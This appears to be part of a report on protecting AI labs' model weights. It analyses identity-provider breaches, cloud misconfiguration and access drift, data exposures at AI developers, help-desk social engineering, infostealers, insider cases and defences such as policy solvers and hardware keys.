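Someone who steals the secret key that an identity provider uses to sign tokens can create a valid token for any user the key covers. The thief never has to sign in, so a strong password and a second factor make no difference. A flaw in how the repository checks tokens can be just as serious. If it checks the signature but not the company name, it may accept a genuine token that the identity provider issued to somebody at another company.

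Providers often use the same key and the same checking code for many customers, so a compromised key or a flaw in the code can expose all of those customers' systems at once. Anthropic recommends multi-factor login and thorough logs as defences that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, but only the logs help against forged tokens.

### The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group broke into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes that the break-in was preventable.

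The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand, and that year it stopped replacing them altogether after the manual process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned anyone that an old key was still active.

The consumer key should not have opened business or government mailboxes, but it did because of a flaw in Microsoft's code. Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one combined list without properly updating the code that checks tokens to distinguish between the two types of key. With the key and this flaw, the group could enter essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The key could also have opened other Microsoft applications. The group chose its targets carefully, probably to avoid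 detection.

The State Department discovered the intrusion. It had paid for a premium licence that logged each time a program opened an email, and its analysts had written a rule to flag unusual access, which raised several alerts on 16 June. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and didn't work out until 26 June that the group was forging tokens. Victims without the premium licence could not look back at what had happened, because Microsoft had never collected those logs for them.

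By 3 July, Microsoft had cancelled the key, fixed the checking code and replaced its other signing keys. The group then tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group stole the key.

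A customer's audit could not have prevented any of this, because customers had neither the key nor the code. Microsoft's own audit might have found the flaw in how keys were checked, at least if someone had told the auditor that consumer keys must never open business accounts. According to the Board, fixing that flaw would have protected the State and Commerce Departments. But the group could still have opened consumer accounts, because the decision to stop replacing keys was not a mistake in code. It is impossible to say whether a code flaw also helped the group steal the key.

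### The 2023 breach of Okta's support system

Okta is an identity provider with more than 18,000 customers. To troubleshoot a problem, its support staff may ask a customer for a recording of their browser traffic. The recording can contain session tokens, which keep users logged in, so someone who steals a token may be able to take over that user's session.

An intruder had access to files in Okta's support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023, according to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* by Okta's security chief (Bradbury, 2023). The intruder used a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's password had been saved to that profile. Okta thinks somebody most likely broke into the employee's Google account or personal device.

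The intruder opened files belonging to 134 Okta customers and used stolen tokens to take over sessions at five of them. A month later, Okta announced that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used its support system (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023). Attackers could use that list to trick help desks.

Here too, customers noticed the intrusion first. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, but Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. The security company BeyondTrust reported similar activity three days later. Okta's investigators searched the logs of opened support cases, but the intruder had gone directly to a page listing files, which created a different type of log entry. They found the downloads only after BeyondTrust gave them the intruder's IP address on 13 October.

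Okta disabled the account, blocked personal Google profiles on its work browsers and cancelled the stolen tokens. It also began tying administrators' sessions to their network, so a token stops working if somebody uses it from another network. Okta later reported that an outside forensic firm had found no further malicious activity and that the breach had not affected its production service.

A code audit by Okta or its customers would not have found a password stored in an employee's private account. Reviewers of the product's design might have suggested tying sessions to networks earlier, which would have made the stolen tokens harder to use. Customers could have protected themselves more simply by deleting the tokens from each recording before uploading it.

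### The 2025 Entra ID token flaw

Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organisations, gives each customer a separate area called a tenant. In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a security researcher, found that he could use a token from his own test tenant to act as any user in almost any other tenant, including its most powerful administrators. MITRE's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-55241*, lists its severity as 10 out of 10.

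*One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes two weaknesses that together could have let an intruder pose as an administrator in another organization's Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users when communicating with each other, and an old interface for managing Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. The intruder could have changed the victim's settings, created accounts and taken control of anything the victim ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. For a lab that trained models there, that could have included the machines holding its model weights.

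No setting would have protected customers, because their access rules did not apply to actor tokens. An attacker could read a tenant's user list and settings through the old interface without leaving a trace in the tenant's logs, though making changes usually left one. Microsoft searched its own records and found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw.

Mollema found the flaw by experiment while preparing conference talks. He changed the tenant number in a test token, expected a refusal, and got an error message suggesting that the token was valid. He reported it on 14 July, and Microsoft had repaired the service worldwide by 17 July without customers having to act. This is an advantage of hosted services over server firmware, where a fix can take months to arrive.

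Of the three cases, a code audit by the provider had the best chance of preventing this one. The missing check was in code that Microsoft owned and could update within days, and "one customer's token must not open another customer's tenant" is an obvious rule to test. But old interfaces are easy to leave out of an audit, and Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, points out that the flaw went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, the security programme that Microsoft announced in November 2023.

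An audit that found the missing check might also have led to too small a fix. Mollema thinks actor tokens should never have existed, because they left no record when issued, bypassed customers' access rules and could not be cancelled during their 24-hour life. Adding the check would have left all of those weaknesses in place, where another flaw could expose them.

### What happens when providers scan their own code

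In 2026 Okta spent several months searching its products for flaws with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and a security version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Guillardoy and Nickels of Okta describe the project in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*. The models scanned millions of lines of code in hundreds of repositories, starting with software that customers install on their own machines. Okta ran both models through four sequences of steps because each tended to find different kinds of flaw. These runs also produced many duplicate findings, and Okta's engineers spent weeks checking and reporting the results.

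The models regularly overrated severity. They might assume, for example, that a program was open to the internet when Okta had configured it otherwise. They worked best with an engineer who knew the code and could direct them to risky parts, such as complicated login steps. Some inaccurate reports still led engineers to real vulnerabilities nearby.

Guillardoy and Nickels don't report the number of flaws or list what the models missed. They write only that guided searches uncovered findings that an agent working alone "may have missed", so Okta's customers can't tell how much safer the product has become. The scan also wouldn't have stopped the 2023 breach, which began with a password that wasn't in Okta's code.

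Anthropic reported in May that Oracle, too, was finding and fixing flaws in its products and cloud several times faster than before. But serious flaws still turn up in hosted login services. In August 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw of maximum severity in Entra ID, which it fixed without customers having to do anything, according to Jones (2026) in *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID*. The flaw let attackers run their own code, and they had already used it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Allowing Remote Code Execution* (2026).

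In November, Microsoft told customers that someone had used a flaw in a related monitoring service to read details of their tenants, including administrators' email addresses (KBY Technologies, *Entra Connect Health Flaw*, 2026). *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) warns that the breach raises the risk of phishing.

Flaws in cloud services are hard to count. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers don't always disclose flaws they can fix without customers installing anything. A lab may therefore never learn that its provider had a flaw, or how long the flaw existed.

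### What the lab can do

A lab can start by asking providers how they protect their signing keys. The Board found better practices at Microsoft's competitors. Google records many tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can reject a forgery even if the signature is valid. Amazon's system ties each signature to one specific request, and Oracle requires a separate pair of keys for each customer. The Board also recommends replacing keys automatically, such as monthly. These measures limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but the lab still has to trust the provider to have them in place. Google's method also can't protect outside services that accept a cloud provider's logins, such as another company's chat tool.

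By default, the cloud provider stores both the lab's encrypted weights and the key. The lab can supply its own key instead, but if it uploads that key to the provider's key storage, the provider still has a copy. A stronger option is to keep the key in the lab's own hardware, so that the provider's storage system must request it whenever it needs to decrypt something. Anyone who copies the provider's disks then gets only unreadable data, and the lab can cut off access by refusing further requests.

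Even if a lab encrypts its weights, it has to decrypt them to use them, so an intruder in the virtualisation layer could read them from memory. An intruder with a forged login could also request the files as an authorised user, and the system would decrypt them. Encryption also creates new risks. If the lab's key hardware fails, its models may not start, and if the lab loses every copy of a key, it loses the weights encrypted with it.

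Confidential computing encrypts memory, which hides the weights from the provider's virtualisation layer. But the 2025 attacks on memory required physical access, which the provider's technicians have. Encryption also doesn't help when the lab's own software accepts a forged login, or when an intruder in the control system deletes the machines.

A lab that suspects its identity provider needs to be able to disconnect it without locking out its own administrators. It can keep a few emergency accounts that don't depend on the usual login service and that use physical security keys stored in a safe. These accounts should be outside the provider's directory, because an emergency account inside Entra ID would have been as exposed to the 2025 flaw as any other account.

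Emergency accounts help the lab recover from a break-in but don't prevent one, and they give attackers another powerful target. The lab should test these accounts regularly and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses one. It can also avoid relying solely on the identity provider for everyday access to its most valuable systems. For example, if the server that holds the weights also requires a signature from a key that only the lab manages, a forged token from the identity provider isn't enough to open it.

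**Independent logs.** The State Department caught the mailbox intrusion because it had detailed logs and knew what normal access looked like. A lab should copy its providers' logs to storage run by the lab itself or a different company, so that an intruder who controls the cloud account can't delete them. It should also keep them for a long time, because Microsoft's usual 30-day limit left doubt about when the mailbox intrusion began. The Board wants providers to keep customers' logs for at least six months at no extra charge.

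Logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and few organisations had examined the huge mailbox log as closely as the State Department did. Logs also don't show activity the provider never recorded, such as the unlogged reading of data that the Entra flaw allowed. The lab can detect some of this activity by recording traffic on its own machines, since copying terabytes of weights is hard to hide.

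A lab that runs its own data centres, including the virtualisation layer, control system and key storage, can audit the code for those layers usefully because it can read the code and install its own fixes. The firmware beneath them may still be closed. The lab also takes on work that the large cloud companies have practised for years, and its early mistakes could be worse than the flaws it hoped to avoid.

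Leasing a building brings only some of these benefits. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has begun leasing computing capacity in dedicated data centres, at a rent of $125.2 billion over five years. This reduces its dependence on competitors, but outside partners will manage the sites, so their staff may still have physical access to the machines. Even a lab that owned all its servers would probably still buy email and staff login services from a company like Microsoft, Google or Okta.

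## Misconfiguration and access rights that drift over time

Customers can expose their own data by choosing the wrong settings, even when the provider's service has no flaws. Companies use cloud storage to host websites and public datasets, so it has to be able to publish files, and it will also publish a folder an engineer marks as public by mistake.

Sometimes each setting looks fine on its own, but the combination is unsafe. In other cases, the settings are safe when audited, but an engineer later changes one by hand to deal with an emergency and forgets to change it back.

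### Declared settings and live state

A company's declared settings are the ones it keeps in text files beside its code. A file might list the accounts that can open a folder, and a tool then sends the list to the cloud provider. The live state is whatever settings the provider's systems currently enforce.

An AI auditor can read the configuration files, but to see the live state it needs a connection to the running system, usually through an account with read-only access to its settings. Without that connection, it has to assume that the live state matches the files.

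Engineers use the term "drift" when a cloud system's live settings stop matching the files that define them. This happens when an administrator changes a permission in the provider's web console without updating the file, or when the tool that applies the files fails partway through.

Access rights can also go out of date even when the files match the live state. Suppose a researcher moves from the training team to the product team. She asks for the permissions her new job needs, but nobody has a reason to ask for her old ones to be removed. After a few such moves, she may have more access than her manager.

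### How three harmless permissions can expose a lab's weights

Suppose a lab hires a contractor to test its models and also stores checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. This example involves three permissions, each with a sensible purpose.

| Permission | Why the lab grants it | Why it is harmless alone |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors may run test jobs and see the results | Testing is what the lab hired them for | By default, a job uses an account that can read only test questions |
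| Anyone who runs a test job may choose which testing account it uses | Different tests need different data | None of the testing accounts can read anything secret |
| A testing account called "nightly" may read the checkpoint store | The usual system for testing checkpoints has broken down | Normally only an automatic scheduler uses this account |

With all three permissions, the contractor can start a job, choose the "nightly" account and have the job copy a checkpoint into its results. The code has no bug, and the system allows each of these requests.

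In March only the first two permissions exist. An AI auditor reads the lab's code and settings files and correctly reports that contractors can't reach the checkpoints. On a Friday in June, the usual testing system fails just before a launch. An administrator uses the web console to give "nightly" access to the checkpoint store for the weekend. The tests succeed, but the administrator goes on holiday without removing the permission.

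In October, somebody steals the contractor's password and can use it to copy the weights. A second audit of the files in September would also have found no problem, because the files still described the settings from March.

A reviewer checking these permissions one at a time would probably approve them all. Checking combinations by hand is infeasible, since a lab with 1,000 permissions has about 166 million possible sets of three.

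### Exposures at AI developers

Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of private data for almost three years, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. They had posted a download link in a public GitHub repository to share some image-recognition models, but the link gave access to the whole storage account, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also let visitors change files, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models that others were downloading.

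The researchers first posted the link in July 2020, and it was due to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October, someone extended it to 2051. Wiz found it in June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) reported that the exposure had put no customer data at risk. It also admitted that its scanner had detected the link, but that the alert had been wrongly marked as a false alarm.

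An AI auditor reading the repository could have questioned a link that granted so much access, but it could not have seen what else was in the storage account. Checking the account's settings would not have helped, because the account still looked private.

In January 2025 Wiz examined the systems that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had connected to the internet. Within minutes it found a database that anyone could open and control without logging in. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, but Wiz does not say how long the database had been open. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. ClickHouse, the database software, is open source, but auditing its code would not have shown that DeepSeek had left its own copy unprotected.

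An audit can more easily find secrets in public code, provided it looks in the right places. For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz searched GitHub for secrets from 50 leading private AI companies, leaving out the few with no presence there. It found verified leaks at 65% of the companies. One access token opened about 1,000 private models. It was in a deleted fork, a copy of a project that outsiders could still read after it was removed. Another company with leaks had no public repositories of its own, only 14 members with GitHub accounts. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply, so some of these secrets may have stayed exposed.

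Anthropic had two exposures within a week in March 2026. The first came from an outside company's content management system (CMS), which Anthropic used to publish its website. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anyone could open close to 3,000 unpublished files without a login, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos and details of a private retreat for chief executives. According to Quartz, Nolan, a Fortune reporter, found the files herself. Anthropic closed access after Fortune contacted it and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". It said the files did not involve its core infrastructure or customer data. Nolan does not say how long the files had been public.

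The second exposure revealed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program users receive to the original code. The file pointed to a complete copy of the source in Anthropic's cloud storage. Security researcher Chaofan Shou found it on 31 March, and within hours others had saved copies on GitHub, so withdrawing the release could not undo the leak.

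*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 500,000 lines of code leaked, but no model weights, customer data or credentials. An early version of the product had leaked similarly in February 2025. The damage was somewhat limited because users already had the compressed code, which a skilled person could study. The leak added the original names and comments, which make the code much easier to understand.

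An audit could have prevented this leak more easily than the website leak. The tool that built Claude Code creates source maps by default, and InfoQ notes that a one-line exclusion or a trial run listing the package's contents would have caught the file. Anthropic was already using Claude to review its code, but the file still got out. An auditor that reads only the source can miss a file that the build process adds later. DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps* quotes Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, as saying that staff had done one manual step of the release incorrectly. He proposed more automation, with Claude checking the results.

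Outsiders reported all of these exposures. Labs may find and fix many more that the public never hears about, since they have little reason to announce them.

### Proving what a policy allows

An access policy is a set of rules about who may do what. Amazon built a tool called Zelkova that turns such policies into logical formulas, as *CloudSec* (2023) explains. Zelkova then passes the formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

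For the invented lab, the solver would look for a request from a contractor's account that reads the checkpoint store and that the policy allows. If the solver finds one, the lab has a concrete example of the problem. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every possible request, including those no tester would have thought to try.

That check would miss the problem in the example, because the contractor's account never reads the checkpoint store itself. The job reads it through the "nightly" account. The lab would have to include that step in the formula or check more broadly where the data can end up. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) takes the second approach for the cloud policies of internet-connected devices, and reports no known earlier work that did so. It also describes an analyser that considers several types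 of Amazon policy together, which matters because one type can grant access that another takes away.

Zelkova can also compare two policies and determine whether one allows anything the other forbids, which is useful against drift. A comparison of the live policies before and after that Friday in June would have shown that "nightly" could now read the checkpoints, even if nobody had thought about contractors.

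A proof applies only to the permissions described in the formula. If the lab gives the solver its settings files and the live permissions are different, the proof doesn't cover the live system. Some formulas also take too long to solve. *CloudSec* reports sudden drops in performance with two widely used solvers. One solution is to write policies in a simpler language, and Amazon developed *Cedar* (2024) partly to make policies easier to analyse.

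*Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers have studied permissions in Amazon's cloud far more than those in Microsoft's Azure. A lab that spreads its models across several providers may therefore get strong proofs for one copy of its weights and much weaker checks for another.

### Finding drift and making access expire

A drift detector regularly downloads the live settings and compares them with the files. It could have flagged the June exception within hours. It could also have reversed the change automatically, but doing so on the Friday evening would have stopped the urgent tests. Most labs would probably want a person to decide whether to reverse a change, at least for systems that are in use.

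The files may give access to the wrong people, so the lab needs a separate list of who should have access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for a list of approved people for each compartment of secret research at the third of their five security levels, with regular checks that the actual permissions match the list.

Some access appears in neither the files nor the live settings. Microsoft's researchers had used a type of link that the user's own browser creates. Wiz points out that Azure keeps no record of its creation, so an administrator can't list the links that exist. To cancel one, the administrator has to replace the key that signed it, which also breaks every other link signed with that key. A lab can avoid this by forbidding such links and putting files for outsiders in a separate storage account.

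Expiry dates work even when nobody notices the problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that administrators get their powers only for a specific task, and that the system automatically remove those powers after a set time. If the June exception had expired on Monday morning, the stolen password would not have given access to the weights in October. At the fourth level, they also recommend that copies of sensitive data become unreadable after a fixed period or when a project ends. This would help with forgotten exports and backups, which often have weaker protection than the original.

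Microsoft now recommends that sharing links last an hour or less. Its own link had an expiry date, but someone extended it by 30 years, so a lab should also limit renewals and have a second person approve them. Short limits are awkward for training jobs that run for weeks. If a job's access expires overnight, the lab may lose hours of expensive computing, and its engineers will soon ask for the longest period allowed.

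### What AI review of settings adds

A model can combine evidence that a policy checker ignores. If it can read the lab's support tickets, it might find the June ticket in which someone promised to remove the exception on Monday, and flag that the permission still exists. It can also inspect a finished package before release, as Cherny suggests, and identify a file that should not be there.

Access to live settings would improve ordinary code audits too. The models that scanned Okta's products sometimes wrongly assumed that a program was open to the internet, which a model with this access could check. A model could also help turn plain-language requirements into formal rules that a solver can test with certainty. Someone still has to confirm that each rule means what the lab intended.

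### Unknown intentions, ignored alerts and unlisted systems

Determining who should have access is the hardest task for any of these tools. A tool can easily check a rule such as "no contractor may read checkpoints", but the lab might have hired one contractor specifically to examine them. That agreement may exist only in an email or in a manager's memory. A model can send the manager a query, but managers tend to approve access they don't understand, because refusing it may stop somebody's work.

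**Too many alerts.** Suppose a lab makes 20,000 permission changes a month, of which 10 are dangerous. A checker that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the others will produce about 400 false alarms, so only about one alert in 45 will be real. Staff who have dismissed 44 harmless alerts may well dismiss the real one too. Microsoft's scanner had already found the dangerous link, but the company still needed Wiz to report it. A lab can reduce the number of alerts by first checking a few strict rules about its most valuable data, such as who can read the weights, and leaving less important settings for later.

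**Unrecorded systems.** A drift detector can't check a server that a researcher set up for a weekend experiment and never recorded. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, only 2% of which required a login at the web connection. Some of the others may be public on purpose or check users in another way, so the number that are misconfigured is uncertain.

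A lab can look for its own unlisted systems by scanning the internet as an attacker would. DeepSeek's database was on an unusual port (a numbered connection point on a computer), so a scan limited to ordinary web ports would have missed it. For systems that outsiders can't reach, the lab can scan its internal network and compare its inventory with its cloud bills, since a forgotten server is still billed. The lab will still miss some systems, such as a contractor's storage account or an employee's personal GitHub page, because they don't appear on its bill.

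## Deceived staff, stolen credentials and insiders

Before opening a file, a system normally checks whether the login is valid and whether that account may open the file. An intruder using an employee's login passes both checks, and so does an employee who has decided to steal. Neither needs a flaw in the code, so a model could audit every line of the login service and the file server and correctly report that both work as designed.

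### How callers deceive a help desk

Suppose an engineer loses the phone with the app she needs to log in. She calls the help desk, which cancels the old phone and lets her register a new one. Every company needs some procedure like this, but a caller who convincingly poses as the engineer can use it to register his own phone in her name and get around even the company's strongest login protection.

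Such calls succeed mainly because help desk agents often have no good way to tell who is calling, and because one agent can often reset any account alone, including an administrator's. Identifying callers is especially hard if the help desk belongs to an outside contractor that serves many companies. Agents also know that refusing a real employee stops that person's work.

Mandiant, Google's incident response arm, sets out stricter checks in *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026). It tells help desks to reject the first check in the table and recommends the others, though all of them can fail.

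| Check | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Employee number, social security number or manager's name | Criminals already have these from earlier breaches |
| Calling back on a known phone number | The attacker has taken over the number or changed the staff directory |
| Live video call with an official ID held beside the face | The caller has a forged ID and software that alters his face |
| Approval from the employee's manager through a separate channel | The manager approves without asking the employee |
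| Visit in person | The agent has never met the employee and accepts a forged ID |

Some attackers call employees and pretend to be the help desk. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks* describes calls from January 2026 in which the attackers said the company was updating its login settings. They sent employees to a fake login page with the company's branding, collected passwords and one-time codes, and registered their own devices. Some login apps try to prevent careless approvals by asking the user to pick a number shown on the login screen, but this doesn't help when the caller can tell the user which number to pick.

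A second gang, BlackFile, also calls its victims. Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, who track it for Google, report that it intercepts logins to get past multi-factor authentication, then uses scripts to copy data from Microsoft 365 and Okta customers. Mandiant says the ShinyHunters calls did not exploit a flaw in any vendor's product.

### Cases at technology companies and their contractors

Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters are loose criminal groups with overlapping members and methods. In August 2022, attackers whom investigators later connected to Scattered Spider texted employees of many technology companies links to fake login pages. At Twilio, which sells messaging services, some employees entered their details, and the attackers reached the data of 209 customers. Three Cloudflare employees also entered their passwords in a nearly identical attack, but the attackers could not log in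 because Cloudflare also required a physical security key.

Press reports attribute the August 2023 cyberattack on Clorox, which makes cleaning products, to Scattered Spider. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, Clorox alleges that the intruder phoned a help desk run by its technology contractor, Cognizant, and that staff there reset passwords and login protections without checking who was calling. Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, which did not include managing security.

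Google, which is also a frontier lab, lost data to this kind of attack in June 2025. Callers associated with ShinyHunters had been persuading employees at various companies to approve a malicious app that exported customer records from Salesforce, a sales database service. Google disclosed that similar activity had affected one of its own Salesforce databases, which held contact details for small businesses, and described the data as basic and mostly public. An attacker would gain much more from an app that could read research documents.

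In November 2025 an attacker used text-message phishing to breach Mixpanel, an analytics supplier to OpenAI, and took the names and email addresses of people who used OpenAI's developer platform.

The best-known break-in at a lab in 2026 was a security test. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, reached OpenAI's private code. They are not known to have deceived any staff. A lab has little reason to publicise a deceptive call that it stopped, so the lack of a well-documented 2026 case is weak evidence of how often criminals try.

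### Passwords and tokens stolen by malware

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from a computer's browser. Criminals spread infostealers widely, for instance inside pirated games, and sell the stolen data. A buyer can then search it for logins at a particular company. Poisoned software packages steal the same kinds of data from developers' machines.

A stolen token can be more useful to a thief than a stolen password, because it may let them skip the second factor. Changing the password may not cancel the token, so Mandiant tells victims to revoke active sessions at once.

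In 2024 criminals used passwords stolen by infostealers to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data. Mandiant and Snowflake told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. Some of the passwords were several years old, and the accounts had no second factor. Requiring a second factor would have protected these customers, but auditing Snowflake's code would not have, because the criminals did not breach Snowflake's own systems.

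A lab can accept logins only from computers it manages, which makes a password saved on a family laptop much less useful to an attacker. It can also shorten sessions or tie each token to the device that received it, but malware running on that device can still act through the open session. Accounts that belong to programs are harder to protect because no person is there to notice a strange login. Mandiant finds that attackers consistently target these accounts, which often have powerful permissions and few alerts.

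### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. According to his indictment, he copied text into a notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

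While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. According to the US Department of Justice, he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's. He moved the documents onto his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the other seven and later sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the decision to overturn the espionage counts,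 according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, and Ding is appealing his remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still collected documents for about eleven months and kept his job until he chose to leave, which is worrying for other labs because a more careful thief might have done better.

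The second case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it recorded him going in and checking behind the television, according to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The complaint also cites questions he asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms and calendars.

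OpenAI fired Alfozan, and he was arrested on 9 October. He pleaded not guilty in November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The judge at first held him as a flight risk, but agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer wrote in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over.

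OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. But whoever planted the device could learn about a new training method or a launch date by recording executives in that room, without accessing a computer that holds secrets.

Outsiders can also pay an insider. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customer data, which the criminals could use to trick those customers. The agents had needed access to customer records to do their jobs. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

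### North Korean applicants for remote jobs

North Korea sends skilled workers to apply for remote technical jobs under false identities. Most appear to want the salary, which helps fund the government, but the job also gives them a company laptop and login. An accomplice in the United States typically keeps the laptop at home and lets the worker control it from abroad. In June 2025 the US Justice Department described schemes that had placed workers at more than 100 American companies. At one company, a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, the workers obtained export-controlled data.

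KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognise deception, hired one of these applicants in 2024. He passed four video interviews and a background check by using a real American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. His work laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it. KnowBe4's security team noticed and cut the laptop off the same evening, and the company reported no loss of data.

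Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. That figure excludes any who got through. A frontier lab pays very well, so it would attract these applicants even if they had no interest in its models.

### Cloned voices and automated checks

People are bad at recognising cloned voices. In experiments published by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid in 2025, listeners judged a clone and a recording of the real person to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They identified AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A help-desk agent with a queue of callers has less chance to concentrate on the sound than a listener in an experiment, and has probably never heard the real employee speak.

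AI also makes it easier to tailor a pretext, the invented story that persuades the victim. In a study from late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. When an automated system researched the recipients online and wrote the emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. Current models are probably at least as persuasive as the ones tested.

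Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some North Korean workers had used Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the work, even though they could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English. A take-home coding test therefore reveals less about an applicant than it used to.

Software meant to detect fake voices is trained on older fakes and can do poorly on newer ones. In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online the year before. On one standard measure, the audio detectors scored 48% lower than on earlier test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as expert human analysts.

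An automated check is more reliable if it ignores the caller's voice. For example, the help desk's software could refuse to reset a login until the employee confirms the request on a second registered device, and help desk staff would be unable to override it. A model can also look for unusual combinations of events, such as a reset followed minutes later by a login from a new country and a large download. The model should not be able to approve resets itself, because a caller might talk it into making an exception, just as he might a person.

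### Stronger logins and stricter resets

A hardware-bound login key keeps a secret inside a physical device and uses it to sign each login. The signature covers the website's address, so a signature made on a fake site won't work on the real one. This protected Cloudflare in 2022. Keys are also cheap by a lab's standards. Two $50 keys for each of 5,000 employees would cost $500,000.

Attackers can get around security keys when there is an easier way to log in. If the system still accepts a text-message code from someone who has forgotten her key, an attacker can claim to have forgotten theirs. The help desk may also register a new key for the wrong person. Even when an employee logs in properly, a key cannot stop her from approving a malicious app afterward, or stop malware from stealing her session.

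Training only partly fills these gaps. Grant Ho and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system through eight months of simulated phishing, and reported in 2025 that trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff. Phone calls may differ from emails, but a lab shouldn't count on every employee to recognise a convincing scam call.

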